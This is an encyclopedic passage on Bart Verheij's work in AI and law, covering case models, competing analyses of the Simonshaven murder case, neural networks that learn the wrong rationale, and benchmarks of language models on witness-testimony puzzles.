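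Verheij gave no systematic method for constructing case models and acknowledged that realistic examples might need too many cases to handle. *Presumptive Reasoning in a Paraconsistent Setting* (Frittella, Kozhemiachenko and Verheij, 2023) later adapted case models to arguments with contradictory assumptions or conclusions.

Heng Zheng extended the approach from evidence to precedents, the earlier decisions that lawyers rely on in new cases. In 2018, he had worked with Verheij and Minghui Xiong on a way for computers to check whether rule-based arguments are valid given a set of cases. In his doctoral research with Verheij and Davide Grossi, he developed "precedent models" and used them to compare precedents. In 2021, Zheng and his supervisors published a formal theory of what makes a decision based on earlier cases hard, which became a theme of his 2024 dissertation.

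### The Simonshaven case

The Simonshaven case was the first full test of case models on a real crime. In 2011 someone violently killed a woman in a recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. The researchers call her Jenny Lourens and her husband Ed, both pseudonyms. Ed, who had been with her, said a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious. A Rotterdam court convicted him of manslaughter in 2012. Police then found that another man, called Perry in the analyses, had killed women in the same area and had a map with several marks, one close to where Jenny died. They found nothing tying him to her death, and in 2015 the appeal court in The Hague convicted Ed again.

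In *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, Verheij (2019) modelled the appeal court's reasoning with fourteen cases. They cover four possibilities: the killer was Ed, the killer was Perry, the killer was an unknown robber, or something else happened. Some findings make an alternative less plausible or rule it out. For example, the finding that Ed's description of the robber did not fit Perry removes the last case in which Perry was the killer. Others, such as Perry's denial of involvement, leave the alternatives unchanged. Given all the evidence, Ed's guilt is conclusive, Verheij's formal counterpart of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

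Verheij set out to reconstruct the court's reasoning and excluded an alternative wherever the court had, so the model does not independently support the conviction. It does show how much evidence the verdict needed. Because Verheij enters Ed's silence last, the possibility that something else happened stays open until Ed declines to explain himself. Verheij also noted that a modeller could always keep one alternative with minimal plausibility, and then guilt would never be conclusive. In his version, any remaining doubt is about whether the model includes everything it should.

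Five other analyses of the case appeared alongside his. In *An Argumentation‐Based Analysis of the Simonshaven Case*, Prakken (2020) built and attacked trees of inferences from the evidence. In *A Scenario Approach to the Simonshaven Case*, Van Koppen and Mackor (2020) compared stories informally. Bex used the hybrid theory, Fenton and colleagues built a Bayesian network, and Christian Dahlman applied Bayes' theorem to one piece or bundle of evidence at a time.

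| Analysis | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verheij | case model | guilt conclusive, following the appeal court |
| Fenton and colleagues | Bayesian network | 74% probability of guilt, below their 95% threshold |
| Dahlman | Bayes' theorem | guilt not proved beyond reasonable doubt |
| Bex | stories and arguments | the story of guilt better than two rivals |
| Prakken | arguments | no verdict, but a list of issues on which it depends |
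| Van Koppen and Mackor | scenarios | similar attacks cast new light on Ed's story |

The analysts did not have the complete case file, and Prakken and colleagues stress that the aim was to compare methods, not to find out who killed Jenny. The methods treated the police's failure to find a robber very differently. Verheij's model eliminates the unknown robber because the investigation established no concrete connection to him. Fenton and colleagues reasoned that the police had secured the scene badly, so a robber could have escaped. Adding both the failed search and the poor handling of the scene lowered their probability of guilt from 96 to 80 per cent.

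Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, argues that neither Prakken nor Van Koppen and Mackor, in their analyses of the case, explain clearly what makes a claim plausible, and so they cannot say clearly when doubt is reasonable. Verheij defines both plausibility and reasonable doubt, but Frank Zenker commented that Verheij's formalism is hard to use without training in logic.

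### Where the numbers come from

The results of the Bayesian analyses depend heavily on the prior probability of guilt. Fenton and colleagues based theirs on opportunity, treating Ed as no more likely to be the killer than anyone else in the wood. This gave a prior of just over 1 per cent. If only ten people had been present, the final probability would have risen from 74 to just over 95 per cent, enough to cross their threshold for conviction. Dahlman chose his prior differently. According to Prakken and colleagues, the opportunity-based method might well have put his result above his threshold too.

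In *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, Meester (2019) considers such calculations unfounded for a whole case. When Dahlman estimated that one bundle of evidence was five times more likely if Ed was guilty, Meester asked: "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?" He also argues that it is not a statistician's or forensic expert's job to set a prior. Dutch courts had dismissed reports of this kind at least five times.

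Fenton and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They varied each of the 99 independent probabilities in their network separately and found that only seven could raise the probability of guilt above 95 per cent. Meester replied that this tests small changes to one network, while another team would have built a very different one. His objection has less force against Verheij, who only needs the cases to be ranked. But someone still has to rank them and decide when a possibility is excluded, and excluding it amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

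Ludi van Leeuwen, a doctoral candidate whom Verheij supervises with Rineke Verbrugge and Silja Renooij, works on this problem. She compared Bayesian networks with case models in a 2019 student project. In 2023 she presented one paper that used agent-based simulations to evaluate networks of criminal scenarios, and another that evaluated methods for setting a prior probability of guilt. Simulations are useful because a researcher can rerun a simulated crime many times and count the outcomes, which is impossible with a real crime.

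In *Casing the Joint* (2026), Van Leeuwen and Hampson built a network with 51 variables for a real supermarket robbery. They set the prior at 0.0001, a rough estimate based on the number of gun-owning men in the area. With all the evidence added, the probability of guilt was 0.998. They then checked whether the network behaved as they expected by calculating the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, adding the evidence step by step, and trying every combination of 16 pieces of evidence.

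Each check exposed problems. The evidence about the gun had no effect, and neither did most of the evidence about a neck tattoo that one witness had seen and the defendant lacked. The strongest item of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 141, was a witness who recognised the robber as her ex-partner only after hearing who the defendant was. Van Leeuwen and Hampson had estimated the probabilities themselves, but thought this testimony deserved much less weight. They treated the mismatches as errors in the network, but acknowledged that their intuitions about the evidence might be wrong instead.

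## AI organised like the law: public views and experiments

Van Leeuwen and Hampson could look for errors in their robbery network because they had estimated every probability themselves. The makers of a neural network have no comparable estimates to check. Training adjusts many internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples, and none of those numbers is a reason that a judge could accept or reject.

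Verheij has argued in public for a different kind of AI since at least 2016. In a talk that year, according to the University of Groningen's *Faculty Spotlight Dr. Bart Verheij*, he said that one innovation, argumentation technology, was needed both to fulfil the dreams about AI and to counter the worries, such as autonomous warfare and the loss of privacy. He developed this idea in his inaugural lecture a year later.

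### Good answers, good reasons and good choices

In *Arguments for good artificial intelligence* (2018), the published text of the lecture, Verheij distinguished two ways of building an intelligent system. In a knowledge system, people enter knowledge directly, often as rules, and the computer reasons with it. In a data system, such as a neural network, the computer learns from examples. He wanted AI to give good answers, have good reasons for them and make good choices, and he thought data systems fell short on all three.

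Verheij granted that in many cases data systems give good answers more frequently than people do, but they also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Google's record of his travels correctly showed him taking the train to Amsterdam, but then showed him cycling the 190 kilometres home. He wanted to tell Google that nobody cycles from Amsterdam to Groningen in two hours, but a data system has no way to accept such a correction.

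He also wanted to ask why Google thought he had cycled. The only explanation was that his journey looked slightly more like the bicycle trips in the data than like the train trips. A data system can also fail to make good choices, because it reproduces whatever is wrong with its data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned from conversations with internet users, became offensive, and was taken offline after 16 hours.

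Verheij argued that knowledge systems can do all three things, but that they do not learn from data, are hard to scale up and cope badly with images. He therefore proposed *argumentation systems*, which would conduct a critical discussion in which reasonable arguments are used to construct, test and evaluate hypotheses. Case models would supply the mathematics, with the cases as the data and the rules that hold in them as the knowledge. His example was a model of 16 cases in which the main rules and exceptions of Dutch tort law are all valid. He had constructed those cases to fit the law, so the example shows that rules can be based on cases, but learning the rules from real, messy court decisions is a much harder problem.

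Verheij presented argumentation systems as a third way to fit AI into society, alongside human control and bans on "killer robots". People could ask such a system for its reasons and argue back. He accepted that they would sometimes lose the argument, as they do in science and politics. This safeguard is weaker than control or a ban, because a person who is right can still lose to a machine that argues better.

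### Why law is the model

In his 2019 presidential address, Verheij told researchers in AI and law that their field had been working on responsible AI for decades and that the rest of AI should follow. He took the form of his argument from Toulmin, who had compared logic with mathematics, technology, psychology, sociology and finally law. AI had already borrowed from the first four, through formal logics, expert systems, models of the mind and societies of simulated agents, and Verheij wanted it to borrow from law next.

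His main example was a 1967 decision of the Dutch Supreme Court about a tower that carried the words "The Netherlands disarm". The court accepted that the sign could violate a provincial regulation on landscape management. But it found no offence, because the regulation conflicted with the constitutional freedom of speech and so was not binding.

The tower case illustrates several reasons why judging involves more than deriving an outcome from rules and facts. Verheij matched them to a list of difficulties that the AI and law researcher Edwina Rissland had drawn up in 1988. Legal rules guide a decision without determining it, and here two of them clashed. Legal terms are "open textured" (their boundaries are unsettled), and someone had to decide that a sign on a tower was a form of speech. A legal question can have more than one defensible answer, but the court has to give one in reasonable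 time, and the answer may change as society changes.

In Verheij's alternative account, judges start with a provisional version of the facts, the rules and the conclusion, then revise all three through discussion until they fit together. He wanted AI to work the same way. He called such AI "hybrid critical discussion systems" because some in his audience might find "argumentation" too narrow. The systems would be hybrid because they would combine machine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, much as law combines past cases with general rules.

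Verheij acknowledged that, after years of work on formal argumentation, he had found that allowing both attack and support produced eleven ways of evaluating arguments, almost none of which mattered in practice. Speaking before today's language models existed, he also said that machines lacked common sense and warned his audience not to believe that this had changed much since 2015.

The comparison with law is also incomplete. Verheij points out that a courtroom debate has an independent judge, but it is unclear who would have that role when a person argues with a machine. Without a judge, the two parties can only try to convince each other.

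### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Verheij asked the same audience to imagine a machine with a single button that always gives the verdict "guilty as charged". Judging by Dutch conviction statistics, it would be right in 91 of 100 criminal cases, but it would be worthless for deciding any of them. Real prediction systems were less absurd but had the same limitation. One predicted US Supreme Court decisions with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 67 per cent for always choosing the most common outcome of the previous ten years. It gave no legal reasons for its predictions.

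A neural network can hide this fault better than the button does. In 1993 Trevor Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit for elderly people who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant had to meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men);
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions;
- be the patient's spouse;
- not be absent from the UK;
- have no more than £3,000 in capital;
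- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or further away if the patient was an out-patient.

Bench-Capon's networks classified more than 98 per cent of applicants correctly, although they had not properly learned the conditions on age and distance. Half of the applicants were eligible and the others failed 4.1 conditions on average, so a network that had missed two conditions would still reject nearly all the ineligible applicants on other grounds. Using four of the six conditions was enough to get 98.95 per cent right, with about 25 mistakes in 2,400 applications. Bench-Capon found that, in what the networks had learned, age began to matter long before 60, and the gap between men and women was about fifteen years instead of five.

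Cor Steging took up this problem with Verheij, first in *The XAI Paradox* (Steging, Schomaker and Verheij, 2019), a conference paper on systems that "perform well for the wrong reasons". *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) then repeated the 1993 experiment with modern networks. It used training sets of 50,000 applicants as well as the original 2,400, to rule out a shortage of data as the explanation for the results. As in the original, each applicant's data included 52 irrelevant features.

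Their method resembles unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately. To test the age condition, they generated 40,000 applicants who all met the other five conditions, so that only age and gender determined eligibility. Of these applicants, 42.5 per cent were eligible. A network that had learned everything except the age condition would approve everyone and be right only 42.5 per cent of the time, however well it did on ordinary test data.

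The team did the same for a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions, and for Dutch tort law. Their version of tort law has ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and in 112 of them someone has to pay damages. Any one of three grounds makes an act imputable to the person who did it, so seven of the eight combinations of those grounds make it imputable. A network that had not learned the imputability condition could therefore score 87.5 per cent even on the test dedicated to it, by always requiring payment.

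In a follow-up the same year, *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij restated the earlier finding that the networks were highly accurate but had not learned all the conditions. They used SHAP and LIME, two common techniques for estimating how much each feature contributes to an output, to see what the networks had learned instead. In a 2022 abstract, *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, they warned that conventional explanation methods do not always detect a wrong rationale.

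Better training data helps. Bench-Capon had also trained networks on rejected applicants who each failed exactly one condition. This reduced the age gap between men and women to the correct five years, though age still began to matter too early. Steging and colleagues also found that they could adjust what a network learned by using specially made data. But someone must already know the correct rules to make such data or the tests. This is easy for an invented benefit but much harder in the areas where people would most like a machine to find the rules.

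### Witness puzzles for language models

Language models, unlike these networks, can state reasons in ordinary language. Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested the models' reasoning by turning attack graphs into puzzles about witnesses (*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, 2025). In every puzzle, a witness should be believed unless there is testimony that the witness is lying.

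In the smallest interesting puzzle, Alice says that the train is late and Bob says that Alice is lying. Nobody accuses Bob, so we believe him and have no reason to believe that the train is late. If Charlie then says that Bob is lying, Bob's accusation fails and we believe Alice again, through the same reinstatement as in the example of Anna's scooter. In a chain like this, we believe that the train is late only when the number of witnesses is odd.

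GPT-4o-mini got the puzzle with Alice and Bob wrong, answering that Alice should be believed because nothing supported Bob's accusation, although the rule requires no support. The larger GPT-4o answered correctly but did badly on chains of four, six or more witnesses, often giving the same faulty reason.

In other puzzles, the accusations branch. Suppose Bob and Charlie both say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's statement counters Charlie's accusation, but Bob's still stands, so the answer is no. GPT-4o followed the chain from Dan through Charlie to Alice, left out Bob's accusation and answered yes. When the team reordered the same statements to start with Dan's, GPT-4o answered correctly.

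The researchers generated 2,500 chains of up to 25 witnesses and 2,540 branching puzzles of up to 15, then shuffled the statements in the branching puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row, added for comparison, shows the score of a program that always answers no.

| Model | Chains | Branching | Branching, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54 | 75 | 83 |
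| GPT-4o | 72 | 52 | 75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65 | 46 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60 | 58 | 79 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 59 | 34 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77 | 87 | 90 |
| Always "no" | 48 | 91 | 91 |

None of the six models scored higher on the branching puzzles than answering "no" every time would. They tended to accept the testimony of the first witness mentioned, which is usually a mistake in these puzzles. Shuffling raised every model's accuracy, but mainly because it weakened this tendency. On a measure that corrects for the shortage of "yes" answers, GPT-4o improved and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got worse.

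OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model built for reasoning, did far better. Because it was expensive to run, the team gave it only 75 chains, and it solved all of them. It then solved 91.6 per cent of 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed. In all 22 of its mistakes, it wrongly answered that the first witness should be believed. The published scores imply that only 12 of these puzzles had "yes" as the answer, so always answering "no" would have scored higher, at 95 per cent.

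All seven models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores don't show what current models can do. Steging and colleagues expected newer models to solve some of the tasks, so they designed their program to keep generating larger tasks. A more lasting limitation is that they scored only the models' final yes-or-no answers. Their work over the years had shown that correct answers can rest on bad reasons, but here they did not check the reasons systematically. They named such a check as the next step.

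### Verheij's position in 2026

When Verheij spoke to Posthuma in May 2026, he still used the three requirements from his lecture: correct answers, comprehensible reasoning and ethically sound choices. He thought the first was "now working fairly well" but the other two remained difficult for current models. In 2019 he had repeated a projection that argumentation systems would arrive by 2025. Judging by his 2026 assessment, AI had not yet reached what he meant by such systems.

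He had changed his description of the problem, though. In 2017 he had said that nobody could ask a data system for its reasons. Now he acknowledged that language models sometimes give a reason, and said the question was whether it is correct: "Often it isn't, but sometimes it is." He also left open whether a model that solves a logic puzzle has worked out the solution or is cleverly reproducing examples from the internet.

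Verheij's own experiments with witness puzzles give more support to his doubt about stated reasons than to the suspicion of plagiarism. The team's program draws on 474 names and 90 statements, so a model is unlikely to have seen a given puzzle before. That makes o1-preview's perfect score on the chains hard to explain as copying, especially as the model sometimes found and used the odd–even pattern. GPT-4o-mini's answer about Alice and Bob, however, is a fluent explanation that contradicts the rule in the question.

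Verheij considered the technology too unreliable for criminal law, where the question is whether someone is guilty. He said that a language model, unlike a calculator, is not guaranteed to be correct. According to him, some colleagues reply that people make mistakes too, and ask what the difference is. He called this an interesting and rather philosophical question, and it led him back to what intelligence is.

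Derksen's estimate of mistaken convictions suggests that the colleagues have a point, since no judge is as reliable as a calculator. But their reply would justify using a machine only if someone knew how often and in what ways it was wrong in real criminal cases. Verheij's story about the bicycle matters here because courts have appeals and rules of evidence to deal with the errors people tend to make, and these may not catch stranger errors.

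He was more relaxed about everyday use. A lawyer at a birthday party had told him he asked Google's AI model employment law questions and then checked the answers. The lawyer wondered whether this was making him stupid. Verheij thought not, as long as people stay critical, though he expected some skills to disappear, as mental arithmetic did with the calculator. A student at the same party said she and her classmates studied with language models all day. He told her she seemed to be doing so sensibly, and that the core of discussion is to listen carefully while keeping one's autonomy.

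This is close to what Verheij now calls *hybrid argumentation*, critical discussion in which people and machines strengthen each other's reasoning. The questions he raises on his website include whether machines can contribute to a reasonable discussion and whether people can reason better with their help. In spring 2025, he and four colleagues, including Khalid Al Khatib and Serena Villata, ran a week-long workshop on hybrid argumentation and responsible AI at the Lorentz Center in Leiden.

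### Policy and public debate

Verheij's contributions to Dutch policy have mostly concerned what kind of AI the country should develop. He was one of the computer scientists behind the Dutch AI Manifesto of 2018. In his summary, the manifesto called for AI that can interact sensibly with people, can justify its outputs and follows society's rules, norms and laws. These only roughly match the three requirements in his lecture, which deal less with social interaction.

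In February 2020 he took part in a round table in the Dutch parliament, where the committee for economic affairs and climate discussed the government's strategic action plan for AI. The same year he wrote an opinion article for the newspaper *de Volkskrant* with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven and the computer scientist Holger Hoos. Its title, as listed in English by the University of Groningen, urged the Netherlands to "take the AI opportunity, now, responsibly!"

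In late 2024 Verheij spoke on responsible AI as critical discussion to actuaries, to a symposium on medical diagnostics and to doctoral students in Pisa. He also sat on a panel about AI and legal risk at the European Central Bank's legal conference that September, and commented for a local broadcaster on whether chatbots would replace teachers.

Verheij has said little about the largest risks of AI. In the inaugural lecture, he described "superior" AI as the idea that human intelligence would fall irrecoverably behind once machines reached general intelligence. He said nobody knows whether there would still be a place for people after that, and added that many researchers enjoy discussing this at parties but spend their working days on more specific problems. He called weapons that decide for themselves whether to attack "altogether scary". In May 2026 he told Posthuma that all sorts of things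 were already going wrong with modern AI and that better technology alone would not solve this. He compared it with social media, which began as easy communication and became a means of influencing elections. In the two lectures and the interview, he takes no position on an AI takeover, a pause in development or special rules for the most advanced models.
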